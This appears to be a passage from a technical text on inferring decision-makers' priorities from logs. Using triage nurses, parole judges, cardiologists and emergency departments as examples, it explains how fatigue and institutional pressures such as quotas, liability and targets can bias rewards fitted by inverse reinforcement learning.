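The log records the nurse's previous action but not her fatigue. The analyst knows how many hours she has worked and how many calls she has taken, but these only suggest how tired she was. Both also rise as the day goes on, and different people ring at different times of day, so a change in her decisions could come from the change in callers. Before correcting for fatigue, the analyst needs to know whether and how it affects her decisions.

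### Noise and caution

Fatigue could make the nurse's choices noisier and less sensitive to differences between callers, or it could make her favour one answer whoever is calling. Referral is the safe answer when she no longer feels able to think a case through, because somebody else will then examine the caller.

Suppose half of her calls come late in the shift, with the same mix of callers as before. In the first version, fatigue halves her log-odds of referral on the late calls. In the second, it adds 1 to them. An analyst who ignores the time and pools all the calls will get these results:

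| Effect of fatigue | High-risk callers referred late | Low-risk callers referred late | Fitted *a* | Fitted *b* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 18.2% | 3.00 | 1.50 | 2.0 |
| Halves her sensitivity | 67.9% | 32.1% | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.0 |
| Adds 1 to referral | 92.4% | 37.8% | 2.85 | 0.94 | 3.0 |

Extra noise moves both referral rates towards 50% and shrinks *a* and *b* by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. (This is exactly true only because her two log-odds are equal and opposite. For a nurse with *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the ratio would fall from 3 to 2.93.) Extra caution raises the ratio from 2 to 3, so the analyst mistakes tiredness for concern about patients. A decision aid built on that estimate would apply some of her late-shift caution to every call, including those at nine in the morning.

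Fatigue could also favour self-care, perhaps because booking an appointment takes longer. Adding 1 to the log-odds of self-care on the late calls would lower the ratio to about 1.5.

The nurse's priorities cannot explain why she refers more callers of both kinds when she is tired, even if she is allowing for her own poorer judgment. If she were too tired to tell callers apart at all, she would know only that one in five is high risk. By her own priorities, a referral would then be worth 0.2 × 3 − 1.5 = −0.9, and she would refer 29% of callers. Poor judgment would favour referral only for a nurse whose ratio was above 5.

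### The parole judges

The best-known evidence is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, and returned to about 65% after the break. Favourable rulings took longer on average (7.4 minutes, compared with 5.2) and needed longer written verdicts, so the paper suggested that tired judges fall back on refusing because it is easier.

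If that is right, a reward fitted to the judges' log would overstate how much they care about keeping prisoners in custody. But the explanation works only if prisoners with weak cases didn't tend to come last. Danziger and colleagues argued that nobody controlled the order. It depended mostly on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and the judge chose when to stop without knowing the details of the next case.

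Weinshall-Margel and Shapard disputed this. People involved in the hearings told them that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in each session, according to Glöckner's *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016). Such prisoners are less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation, but Glöckner points out that they didn't report whether it was as large.

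Glöckner's own objection would apply even if the cases came in random order. He simulated a judge who never tires and never makes a mistake, but who avoids starting a long case just before a break. Favourable rulings take longer, so with five minutes left only 12% of the favourable cases would still fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. Since 36% of all cases are favourable, the share among those that fit is

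0.36 × 0.12 / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 13%.

The judge postpones the longer cases to the next session, so that session opens with an unusually high share of favourable rulings. The simulated decline in favourable rulings looked much like the real one.

This assumes that the judge can roughly guess how long the next case will take. When Glöckner removed that assumption, a smaller decline of about 15% remained, because Danziger and colleagues had dropped the last 5% of cases in each session and successive rulings were slightly correlated. The simulation shows that most of the pattern could have arisen without fatigue, though the judges may still have been tired at times. An explanation without fatigue is also more plausible because the fall from 65% to 5% is equivalent to nearly two standard deviations, whereas a replication by 23 laboratories found that mental depletion had an effect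 of only 0.04 standard deviations.

An analyst with a triage log could make the same mistake. Nurses who choose when to take a break may wait until they finish a difficult call, which would make the calls just before breaks unusually difficult. Scheduled break times are therefore safer to use than actual ones.

### Nurses on telephone lines

Two studies of real telephone triage are much more similar to the invented nurse's case, and their results appear to conflict. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) covers about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on a Scottish medical helpline. The odds that a nurse would arrange for the caller to see another health professional the same day rose by 5.5% with each call she had taken since her last break, and by 49% on average from just after one break to just before the next. Time since the start of the shift made no significant difference.

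Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) studied nurses on a similar Swedish line in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. The study was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the hypotheses and methods before the researchers had access to the data. They had first explored 203,100 earlier judgments to find comparisons in which fatigue varied but the callers didn't.

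They settled on two comparisons. The first compared morning-shift and afternoon-shift nurses in the early afternoon, when the shifts overlap. By then the morning nurses had worked an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked 0.6 hours and taken about 4. Both groups received calls in nearly random order from the same pool of callers. The second compared calls just before a break with calls just after it, during busy periods.

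Andersson and colleagues predicted that tired nurses would rate calls as more urgent and would more often give the rating they usually gave to that type of call. The results were as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Comparison | Calls with an urgency rating | Difference in urgency, in standard deviations | Odds of giving the usual rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of shift against start of shift | 9,648 | 0.05 higher (−0.002 to 0.10) | 1.07 times (0.94 to 1.20) |
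| Before a break against after it | 3,794 | 0.04 lower (−0.10 to 0.02) | 0.91 times (0.77 to 1.06) |

They also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as probable if fatigue had no effect as if it had one. These figures overstate the evidence for "no effect" because they rest on a prior assumption that fatigue might easily change urgency by 10 points, on a scale that runs only from 0 to 4. Under that assumption, the Bayes factor will favour "no effect" whenever the true effect is small. If they had instead assumed effects of around a tenth of a point, the overlap result for urgency would have favoured an effect of fatigue by about three to one. The intervals are more informative, and they rule out large effects.

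Even the upper end of the overlap interval, a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, would have little effect on the estimate of the invented nurse's ratio. It is roughly equivalent to adding 0.19 to the log-odds of referral, and if that happened on half of her calls, the analyst would estimate the ratio as 2.1. The Scottish result would have a larger effect, raising the estimate to 2.3 if the log-odds rose steadily from zero to 0.40 between breaks, in line with the 49% increase in the odds.

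#### Why the findings differ

Neither study found a clear effect from the length of the shift. They disagree about breaks, but the Swedish comparison may have been too weak to detect an effect that builds up with each call. It compared runs of at least five calls before and after a break, so some of the "rested" calls came after a nurse had already taken several since returning. Andersson and colleagues also had to infer breaks from gaps of 8 to 40 minutes between calls, and nurses may have spent some of those gaps on paperwork.

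Julia Allan and Mona Maier, who study decision fatigue, raised that problem when they reviewed the plan, according to Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File*. They also worried that some afternoon nurses would already be hours into their shift. Andersson and colleagues' explanation reassured them, and the averages of 6.5 and 0.6 hours suggest that the groups differed as intended.

The Scottish result could partly reflect sicker callers rather than fatigue, because long runs of calls without a break may happen at busy times, when callers may also be sicker. The outcomes also differed. The Scottish study measured a decision about what to do, whether to arrange a same-day appointment, while the Swedish nurses rated urgency using software that guided them through the symptoms. That software might make a tired nurse's ratings more consistent, but Andersson and colleagues had no data on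 how the nurses used it.

The same research group had earlier reported an effect in a different setting, where orthopaedic surgeons scheduled more operations when they were rested (Linköping University, 2019). The share of patients scheduled for surgery fell from about 40% for the first patient of a half-day shift to about 20% for the last. But clinics set the order of appointments in advance, so the later patients may have needed surgery less.

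Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, found 82 relevant publications, 72 of them quantitative. They reported a significant effect in 45% of the quantitative tests of decision fatigue. That is far more than chance would produce, but the count can't show how many of the effects came from changes in the cases rather than fatigue, or how many null results went unpublished. Maier and colleagues also found that researchers defined and measured fatigue inconsistently. Andersson and colleagues observe that the direction of the effect is rarely obvious beforehand and is easy to explain afterwards. Researchers have used fatigue to explain both a surgeon's reluctance to operate and a nurse's readiness to refer.

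The evidence doesn't justify a standard correction for fatigue. An analyst should look for an effect of fatigue in the log being analyzed and expect it to be modest at most.

### Telling fatigue from a change in callers

The Swedish data show how a change in callers can look like fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 19.3% at around six in the evening, an increase of 0.32 in the log-odds. That is more than three times the effect that the overlap comparison suggests. Andersson and colleagues found that the mix of complaints, such as chest pain and sore throats, changed during the day. This made a call's position within a shift a poor measure of fatigue, because position rises with the time of day.

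Recording the type of complaint helps but may not be enough. Suppose afternoon callers are sicker than their risk flags suggest, and the nurse can hear it. If this adds 1 to her log-odds of referral, she will refer 92.4% of callers flagged as high risk and 37.8% of those flagged as low risk, the same rates as if tiredness had made her cautious.

The test is to compare nurses who take calls at the same time of day but have worked for different lengths of time. This is what each explanation predicts for calls at three in the afternoon, with the referral rate for high-risk callers first and for low-risk callers second:

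| Explanation | Nurse near the end of her shift | Nurse who has just started |
|---|---|---|
| Callers are sicker in the afternoon | 92.4% and 37.8% | 92.4% and 37.8% |
| Fatigue makes nurses cautious | 92.4% and 37.8% | 81.8% and 18.2% |
| Fatigue halves nurses' sensitivity | 67.9% and 32.1% | 81.8% and 18.2% |

A change in callers affects both nurses, while fatigue from work affects only the first. In a full log, the analyst can make the comparison with the formula

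log-odds of referral = *a*·*x* − *b* + λ + τ + δ·*h*,

where λ is a constant for each nurse, τ a constant for each half-hour of the day, *h* the hours the nurse has worked and δ the effect of each hour. The constants τ absorb whatever changes for everyone at once. To test for noise as well, the analyst can let the effect of the caller's risk vary with *h*.

The test has three requirements:

- Shifts must start at different times. If every nurse starts at eight, the time of day determines the hours worked, and no amount of data can separate τ from δ.
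- Calls must go to the next free nurse, so that both groups draw on the same callers.
- Each nurse should work both early and late shifts, as most did in Sweden. Otherwise the analyst may be comparing different kinds of nurse.

It also needs a lot of data if the effect is small. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting an increase of 1 in the log-odds, the analyst would need about 80 low-risk calls in each group. For an increase of 0.1, the number is about 10,000.

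The test misses tiredness that depends on the time of day rather than on how long someone has worked. If everyone tires at three in the afternoon, τ will include the effect and the analyst will attribute it to the callers. Playing the same recorded calls to nurses at different hours would avoid this problem but would be less realistic. A company that pays people to rate a language model's answers could avoid it more easily, by shuffling the answers so that their difficulty doesn't change over a session.

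A nurse's decisions may change in the last calls of a shift for reasons other than fatigue. She may hurry because she wants to go home on time, and she may also have stopped saving appointments for later callers. The analyst should therefore check whether the result holds without those calls.

#### Checking against outcomes

Outcomes can help show whether a change in decisions did harm. Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, studied 26,501 decisions by a bank's credit officers on whether to let struggling businesses restructure their loans. For a typical application, the approval rate was 36% before eleven in the morning and about 4 percentage points lower between one and two in the afternoon. It recovered after three and fell again after five. Baer and Schnall estimated that if the officers had always decided as they did early in the day, the bank would have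 approved 569 more requests and 32 more loans would have been repaid, bringing in about $509,000.

The recovery in mid-afternoon is consistent with fatigue that rest relieves, and the analysis controlled for each loan's credit rating, size and payment history. But it compared different times of day, so it can't fully rule out that the applications also differed. The estimate of 32 loans also assumes that approval itself made repayment more likely. If officers approved businesses that seemed healthier in ways the database didn't record, some of those loans would have been repaid without approval.

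### Measuring fatigue from doctors' notes

Hours worked are a crude measure of fatigue, because a doctor can be exhausted on her first day back and alert on her fifth day in a row. In *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue*, Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan (2023) tried to measure fatigue from what doctors wrote. Using records of 129,228 visits to one hospital's emergency department, they trained a model to distinguish notes by doctors who had worked at least five of the previous seven days from notes by doctors on their first shift in a week. Given one note of each kind, the model could tell which was which about 60% of the time. It also gave higher fatigue scores to notes that doctors wrote on night shifts or after seeing many patients.

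Hsu and colleagues then looked at the yield of testing for heart attacks, meaning the share of tests that found one. The published version, *A machine learning model using clinical notes to identify physician fatigue* (2025), reports that yield was 19% lower for each standard deviation increase in the fatigue score. When they used the number of days worked instead of the score, they found no effect.

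Hsu and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence that the notes measure fatigue better. Another explanation is that the score partly reflects differences between patients. Doctors who had worked many days saw much the same patients as those who had not: only 10 of 154 types of complaint differed significantly, about as many as chance would produce. But that check compared patients by days worked, not by score, and the score varies from one patient to the next. The model treats predictable wording as a sign of fatigue, but an alert doctor may also write a predictable note about a routine patient, who is less likely to be having a heart attack. The study controlled for the main complaint and demographics, but patients with the same complaint can differ a great deal.

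Notes written by a language model add to this doubt, because they scored 74% higher than doctors' notes even though software doesn't get tired. The score is useful for finding notes that deserve a closer look, but it is too uncertain for an analyst to use in a model as a measure of the doctor's fatigue.

Even if fatigue did cause the lower yield, the yield alone wouldn't show whether fatigue had reduced sensitivity or increased caution. When the invented nurse is fresh, 53% of the callers she refers are high risk. This falls to 35% if fatigue halves her sensitivity and to 38% if it makes her more cautious. The number of high-risk callers she fails to refer distinguishes the two much better. Out of 200 high-risk callers, she misses 36 when fresh, 64 when her sensitivity is halved and only 15 when she is more cautious.

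### Including fatigue in the model

If the test finds an effect, the simplest remedy is to estimate the nurse's weights only from calls early in the shift or soon after a break. In the triage example, this gives a ratio of 2 for either kind of fatigue. Using half of 1,000 calls would widen the 95% range from 1.7–2.3 to about 1.6–2.4, but this loss of precision is small compared with the error in an estimate of 3.

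To use every call, the analyst can include both kinds of fatigue:

log-odds of referral = (*a*·*x* − *b*)/(1 + κ·*h*) + δ·*h*,

where κ is the growth in noise and δ the growth in caution with each hour. The nurse's weights are then those that apply when *h* is zero. The Scottish and banking results suggest counting *h* from the last break, perhaps with a separate term for the whole shift. If the callers also change during the day, the model needs the constants for time of day as well.

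The formula relies on the nurse's priorities staying the same all day. With only early and late calls to compare, there are four referral rates and four unknowns, so the model can fit almost any pattern. The late rates of 92.4% and 37.8% would fit equally well if she were not tired but cared less about saving appointments, with *b* falling from 1.5 to 0.5. It is reasonable to assume that her priorities don't change during the day, but this can't be confirmed from the log.

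#### Missed actions

Fatigue can also make an operator fail to act. Ravari, Jiang and colleagues include this in their model of computer network defenders in *Adversarial Inverse Learning of Defense Policies Conditioned on Human Factor Models*. The defender acts in time with probability ζ, so a tired defender with ζ = 0.2 misses four actions in five. Two other parameters describe the defender's expertise and risk tolerance. Ravari and colleagues adapted adversarial IRL so that both the policy and the reward depend on all three.

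Missed actions would distort the nurse's ratio in a third way. If she failed to complete half the referrals she meant to make late in the shift, and the log recorded those calls as self-care, the analyst would estimate a ratio of 1.25, the same as when no appointments were available for a quarter of calls.

In a simulated factory network under attack, the adapted method estimated the defenders' rewards more accurately than a method that ignored the differences between defenders. This is weak evidence about real operators, because the defenders were programs and Ravari and colleagues assumed that the analyst already knew each one's fatigue, expertise and risk tolerance. They concluded that fatigue had little effect on the recovered reward, but that finding may concern risk tolerance instead, because the numbers for these three traits seem to be in a different order in the definition and the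 results.

The design also suits prediction better than audit. In the formula for the reward,

*R* = *R*(security) − *z*·*C*(action),

*z* is 1 if the defender acts and 0 if she misses the chance. An action she never took should reasonably carry no penalty. But because the fitted reward as a whole depends on ζ, the same person can appear to have different priorities when tired. An auditor needs one reward for each person, with fatigue affecting only how that person acts on it.

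#### Looking less far ahead

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the reward separate from how far ahead a person plans. The method learns one reward and several policies that pursue it, each adding up rewards over a different number of steps. A second program then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation. The paper doesn't study fatigue, but its method could represent a tired operator who stops thinking ahead.

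In the earlier example of the last appointment, the nurse refers 73% of high-risk callers and 12% of low-risk ones because she is thinking about the next caller. If she became too tired to do so, the figures would rise to 82% and 18%, and an analyst who looked only at these calls would think she had become more cautious. Calls taken when there are plenty of appointments would show which had happened, because a nurse who is only too tired to think ahead will refer callers at her usual rates, while a more cautious one will still refer more.

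Kim and colleagues tested the method on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated motorway:

| Method | Pedestrians' actions predicted | Drivers' actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Mix of planning depths fixed within each attempt | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mix of planning depths that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying the actions directly | 68.9% | 79.4% |

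Letting the planning depth vary clearly improved the predictions but had less effect on the inferred reward. That reward correlated with the one from ordinary adversarial IRL at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, nearly as closely as the rewards from two runs of the same method. The participants' true rewards were unknown, so the study can't show whether the new estimates were more accurate. One measure of how drivers changed their planning near other cars also varied considerably between training runs.

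Kim and colleagues suggest checking the inferred planning depth by putting the same person under time pressure. To study fatigue, an analyst could compare the same nurse at the start and end of a shift, with the same number of appointments left. But a long queue can also shorten anyone's planning, and a nurse hurrying to meet a target may look exactly like a tired one.

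## Separating institutional pressure from priorities

Institutional pressure is easier to date than fatigue because somebody chose to impose it and often wrote it down. An analyst can find out when a referral target began and who enforced it, but must still estimate how much it changed a nurse's choices. The analyst must also decide whether to remove that effect from the inferred priorities, because some rules protect patients the nurse never speaks to.

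### Rules that remove options and rules that make them costly

Some rules take an option away. If a protocol requires nurses to refer every caller with chest pain, those calls contain no evidence of how a nurse weighs an appointment. The analyst should drop them, as he dropped the calls when no appointments were left. Targets, liability and supervision usually leave the option open but make the operator worse off for choosing it.

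An analyst who knows the nurse's earlier referral rates can often tell whether a new rule blocks some referrals or makes every referral more burdensome for her. Suppose the rule lowers her rate for high-risk callers from 81.8% to 62.2%. If it blocks referral in 24% of calls, regardless of the caller's risk, her rate for low-risk callers will fall in the same proportion, from 18.2% to 13.9%. If it makes every referral more burdensome, her rate for low-risk callers will fall to 7.6%, because the added burden mostly discourages the referrals she had least reason to make.

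A very high penalty looks much like a ban. If the penalty for each referral rose by 5, the nurse would refer only about 3% of high-risk callers, and a short log might contain no referrals.

### The referral quota

Suppose the manager sets a quota, and the prospect of exceeding it lowers the nurse's log-odds of every referral by 1. Her log-odds are now

*a*·*x* − *b* − *q*,

where *q* = 1 is the effect of the quota, and *a* = 3 and *b* = 1.5 as before. She refers 62.2% of high-risk callers and 7.6% of low-risk ones. An analyst who leaves out the quota will estimate *a* = 3 and *b* = 2.5, a ratio of 1.2 instead of 2.

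Knowing that the quota exists doesn't solve the problem, because her choices depend only on the sum of *b* and *q*. Each of these explanations fits the log perfectly:

| Her own cost of an appointment (*b*) | Effect of the quota (*q*) | Ratio *a*/*b* | High-risk and low-risk callers referred under the quota | High-risk and low-risk callers referred after it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 | 1.2 | 62.2% and 7.6% | 62.2% and 7.6% |
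| 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 62.2% and 7.6% | 81.8% and 18.2% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 62.2% and 7.6% | 92.4% and 37.8% |

If the quota affects every call equally, no log kept wholly under it can separate these explanations, however long it is. Once the quota ends, about 60 calls with the usual mix of callers would give the analyst a four-in-five chance of telling a nurse with a ratio of 2 from one with a ratio of 1.2.

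This assumes that nothing else changed at the same time and that habit didn't delay the nurse's response. The analyst can check for other changes by looking at a second site that kept the quota. If referrals rose there too, the end of the quota can't fully explain the rise at the first site.

The analyst may not have to wait for the quota to end if its effect varies. Suppose the manager counts referrals each week. The nurse has little reason to hold back referrals on Monday and a strong reason on Friday of a busy week, so comparing her advice to similar callers on the two days may show how much the quota matters. The comparison would understate the quota's effect if she plans ahead and already holds back on Monday.

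### Liability and supervision

A quota makes referral costly, but fear of a lawsuit makes it costly not to refer. How this affects the fitted ratio depends on which callers the nurse worries about:

| Pressure on the nurse | High-risk callers referred | Low-risk callers referred | Fitted *a* | Fitted *b* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 18.2% | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Quota lowers the log-odds of every referral by 1 | 62.2% | 7.6% | 3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
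| Fear of lawsuits adds 1 for high-risk callers only | 92.4% | 18.2% | 4 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Fear of lawsuits adds 1 for every caller | 92.4% | 37.8% | 3 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Quota, and fear of lawsuits about every caller | 81.8% | 18.2% | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |

In the last row, the two pressures cancel each other out, so the analyst gets the right ratio by luck. If the manager then dropped the quota, the nurse would refer far more callers than he expected.

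To estimate the effect of liability, the analyst needs cases in which the risk of a lawsuit differs but the patients and the work are similar. He could compare the same nurses' decisions before and after a change in the law, or their decisions about similar callers who can and can't sue. Supervision is easier to study, because a manager can choose at random which calls to monitor and tell the nurse when a call is being monitored. A difference in decisions between monitored and unmonitored calls would then show the effect of being monitored, though not of supervision in general.

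### Inferring a ban from what people never do

Sometimes the analyst doesn't know what the rules were. Constraint inference is a family of methods for working them out from behaviour. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a reward they already know and look for the bans that best explain why people didn't pursue it in the expected way. If *C* is a set of bans and the log contains *N* recorded paths (sequences of situations and actions), the probability of the log is

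P(log|*C*) = Π exp(*R*(path)) / *Z*(*C*)^*N*,

where *R* is a path's total reward, the product runs over the recorded paths, and *Z*(*C*) is the sum of exp(*R*) over every path that *C* permits. If any recorded path breaks a ban, the probability is zero. Banning something that nobody did makes *Z* smaller and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged, so the log becomes more probable. The method has four steps:

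1. Use the known reward to calculate how often people should reach each situation, take each action or encounter each feature.
2. Rule out any ban that somebody in the log broke.
3. Add the ban that removes the largest share of the expected behaviour.
4. Recalculate and repeat until the improvement falls below a threshold.

Without the threshold, the method would treat as banned everything that people happened not to do. Suppose the nurse could also offer to ring a caller back in an hour, and the known reward implies that she would do so in 20% of calls. If she never does so in 100 calls, that outcome would be certain under a ban but would have a probability of about 1 in 5 billion if callbacks were allowed.

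The threshold can also make the method miss real bans. Scobee and Sastry measure the improvement per path, which equals −log(1 − the share of expected behaviour removed), and they use a threshold of 0.1 in their examples. If each call is one path, the method will never detect a ban on something the nurse would otherwise do in fewer than 9.5% of calls, even in a log of a million calls. In their grid-world test, the method missed a ban on a diagonal move that took people away from the goal, because hardly anyone would have made that move anyway.

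They also tested the method on 16 volunteers walking across a room. They first learned a reward from people crossing the empty floor, then put an obstacle in the way. The method detected an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others as blocked. An analyst could use the same design on a triage line by estimating the nurse's weights before a rule began, then holding them fixed while looking for the rule.

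*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes maximum entropy methods as among the most studied in this field. It notes that Scobee and Sastry's version assumes that the analyst knows the reward and that nobody in the log broke a rule. The second assumption makes their method unsuitable for the quota. The nurse still refers 7.6% of low-risk callers, so a ban on referring them cannot fit her log.

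#### Larger problems and softer rules

Scobee and Sastry check possible bans one at a time, which is impractical when situations are continuous. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a neural network to score whether each action is permitted in each situation. A simulated operator then learns to maximize the known reward using only permitted actions. The network lowers its score for actions that the simulated operator takes but the real expert doesn't, and the cycle repeats. A penalty discourages unnecessary bans.

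In one example, two bridges lead to a goal. The shorter bridge has a lion on it, but the simulator doesn't include the lion. The expert takes the longer bridge, so the method infers that something must be wrong with the shorter one.

This approach doesn't require a model of how situations change, but it still needs the reward and a simulator to practise in. Anwar and colleagues argue that the main task is often easy to write down and that the things to avoid are harder to specify. That is true when the task is to reach a goal quickly, but in an audit the reward is what the analyst is trying to find.

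In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) replace bans with penalties, which suits a quota much better. They write the reward people act on as the known reward minus a penalty, and estimate the penalty by maximum entropy. If the analyst knows that the nurse's *b* is 1.5, the method gives the correct penalty of 1, but if he wrongly believes *b* is 2, he gets a penalty of 0.5 and an equally good fit.

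#### Learning the rules and the priorities together

In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) try to jointly learn people's priorities and the bans they must obey, where the priorities differ between people but the bans are shared. Their method alternates between estimating which type of person produced each path and refitting the priority weights for each type. It then adds any ban that makes the whole log sufficiently more probable.

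In their test, simulated walkers crossed a small grid in which water was off limits. Half liked grass and half liked rocks. From 20 unlabelled paths, the method recovered both preferences and the ban on water. It also wrongly banned some ordinary squares because nobody had visited them. An analyst might similarly conclude that nurses are forbidden to send ambulances to people with sore throats because no nurse in the records had done so.

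On a five-by-five grid, the error in the inferred bans was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a version of Scobee and Sastry's method and 0.36 for the neural network. Distinguishing the two types seems to have contributed little to this low error. Over 50 simulated logs, the error averaged 0.023 with two types and 0.027 when the method treated everyone as the same type, a small difference compared with the variation between logs.

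The method assumes that the analyst knows how many types there are, and it can't represent a rule that people sometimes break. Pooling data from more nurses wouldn't solve the quota problem either. If each nurse *k* has her own cost *b*ₖ and all the nurses face the same *q*, the analyst can add any amount to *q* and subtract it from every *b*ₖ without changing any prediction. The walkers' feelings about water are uncertain for a similar reason. The method gave water a negative weight for both types, but nobody had the chance to cross it.

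#### Written rules and actual rules

An analyst who takes the rules from the handbook instead can get the operator's criteria wrong. *Learning Acceptability Criteria from Good and Bad Decisions* (Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi, 2022) gives an example from radiotherapy, where planners propose a treatment and an oncologist accepts or rejects it. Most of the accepted plans in the study missed at least one clinical guideline, while oncologists may reject plans that meet them all because they think a better one is possible.

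Their method therefore looks for limits that separate the accepted plans from the rejected ones. They point out that rejected plans are valuable because an analyst who is free to invent limits can make any choice look optimal. Most logs contain only the actions people took. If a triage service also recorded the referrals a supervisor overturned, the analyst could see what limits the supervisor imposed.

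### Priorities that drift and rules that change suddenly

The example so far has assumed that the nurse's weights stay the same. Her priorities may change gradually over several years, while a new rule can change her behaviour overnight. If a quota covers the second half of a log and the analyst fits one set of weights to the whole log, he will get a ratio of about 1.5, which describes neither half.

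Fitting each week separately causes the opposite problem. With 100 calls a week, estimates of *b* would typically range from 0.9 to 2.1 even if nothing had changed. Cha (2025), in *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks*, instead fits all the periods together and penalises changes between them. The method chooses weights θₜ for each period *t* that minimise

Σ loss(θₜ) + λ·Σ *d*(θₜ, θₜ₋₁),

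where the loss measures how badly the weights explain that period's decisions, *d* measures how far they moved since the previous period, and λ sets how strongly the method resists change.

The choice of *d* matters when a rule changes suddenly. Suppose the weekly estimates of *b* were exact and jumped from 1.5 to 2.5 when the quota began. With squared error as the loss, a penalty on squared changes and λ = 2, the fitted values would be 1.58, 1.67 and 1.83 in the three weeks before the quota and 2.17, 2.33 and 2.42 in the three weeks after it began. The nurse would appear to have started responding to the quota before anyone announced it. A penalty on the absolute size of changes would keep the jump in the right week.

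Cha also gives a version that updates the weights as each decision arrives. Its total extra loss, compared with someone who knew the changing weights all along, is guaranteed to be at most a constant multiple of √*T*·(1 + *V*), where *T* is the number of periods and *V* is the total distance the weights moved. A single quota adds a fixed amount to *V*, so the average extra loss shrinks as the log grows. If the weights keep moving at a steady rate, *V* grows as fast as *T* and the guarantee becomes useless. Cha tested the methods only on two simplified allocation problems, where linking the periods was a reasonable compromise between adapting too slowly and following every fluctuation.

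These methods can show when the fitted weights changed but not why. If the analyst knows when the quota was in force, he can include it directly:

log-odds of referral = *a*·*x* − *b*ₜ − *q*·*z*ₜ,

where *z*ₜ is 1 during the quota and 0 otherwise, and *b*ₜ may change only slowly. The model then attributes sudden changes on the right dates to the quota and gradual ones to the nurse. It would get this wrong if the manager enforced the quota a little more strictly each month. It would also get it wrong if the announcement persuaded the nurse that appointments were scarcer than she had thought, because her own *b* would then jump on the same day.

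### Doctors who move to another region

When no rule changes, the analyst may still be able to follow people who move between workplaces. *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles* (Molitor, 2018) studied American cardiologists who moved to another region. Soon after a heart attack, a cardiologist can pass a thin tube into the patient's arteries to look for blockages, which often leads to surgery or a similar procedure. The more cautious approach is to start with drugs.

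The 2016 version of Molitor's study used insurance claims for 669,397 heart attacks between 1998 and 2012. Of the 19,945 cardiologists who treated them, 3,089 moved between regions. On average, 43% of patients had the invasive procedure within two days, but rates in the middle half of regions differed by up to 10 percentage points. Heart attacks suit this design because patients can't travel far for treatment and usually see whichever cardiologist is on call, so doctors have little chance to attract the patients they prefer to treat.

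Molitor found that when a cardiologist moved, their rate changed by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points for every point of difference between the old region and the new one. A cardiologist who moved from a region with a rate of 38% to one with 48% would see their own rate rise by 6 to 8 points. Molitor concludes that the setting explains 60 to 80% of regional differences in how doctors behave, so an analyst who attributed the whole gap between two regions to doctors' priorities would be mostly wrong.

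Molitor found that cardiologists who moved to more aggressive regions had been no more aggressive than their colleagues before the move. This suggests they weren't choosing regions that already suited them, which would have made the setting look more important than it is. Their behaviour changed within the first year and then stayed the same, which fits a response to new conditions better than slow learning from new colleagues. A lack of equipment doesn't seem to be the main reason, since 89% of patients went to hospitals that could perform the procedure and the results hardly changed when Molitor looked only at those patients.

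This is strong evidence that a log from one workplace can't be read as a record of personal priorities. But the setting includes much more than pressure. Molitor's examples are financial and legal incentives, hospital capacity and the skills of nearby colleagues, and the study doesn't estimate the effect of liability separately. A cardiologist who performs more procedures because her new colleagues are better at them may have the same priorities as before. The habits and training she brings with her also affect her decisions, along with her priorities.

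### The four-hour target in English emergency departments

Since 2004, English hospitals have had to treat, admit or discharge nearly all emergency patients (98% at first, 95% from 2010) within four hours of arrival. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) studies how this target changed doctors' decisions.

Staff were under considerable pressure. According to an earlier version by Gruber and colleagues, a hospital that missed the weekly target in 2011–12 was fined about $300 for each late patient, while the average payment for treating a patient was $140. Managers could lose their jobs, and computer screens in many departments changed colour as a patient's time ran out.

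Waiting times weren't systematically recorded before the target, so Gruber and colleagues couldn't compare the two periods. Instead, they used the large number of patients who left just before the four-hour mark. They estimated what the distribution of waiting times would have been without the target, and used this to work out how many patients staff had hurried through. To find the effect on treatment, they had to assume that staff didn't choose particular kinds of patient to hurry. Patients whose waits became shorter had much the same recorded characteristics as the rest, which supports this assumption.

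The target cut waiting times by an average of 21 minutes for the patients it affected, and by 59 minutes for those who would otherwise have waited more than four hours. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients. The extra patients received little treatment on the ward, which suggests that doctors admitted them mainly to meet the target. A reward fitted to these decisions would overstate how much the doctors valued admission.

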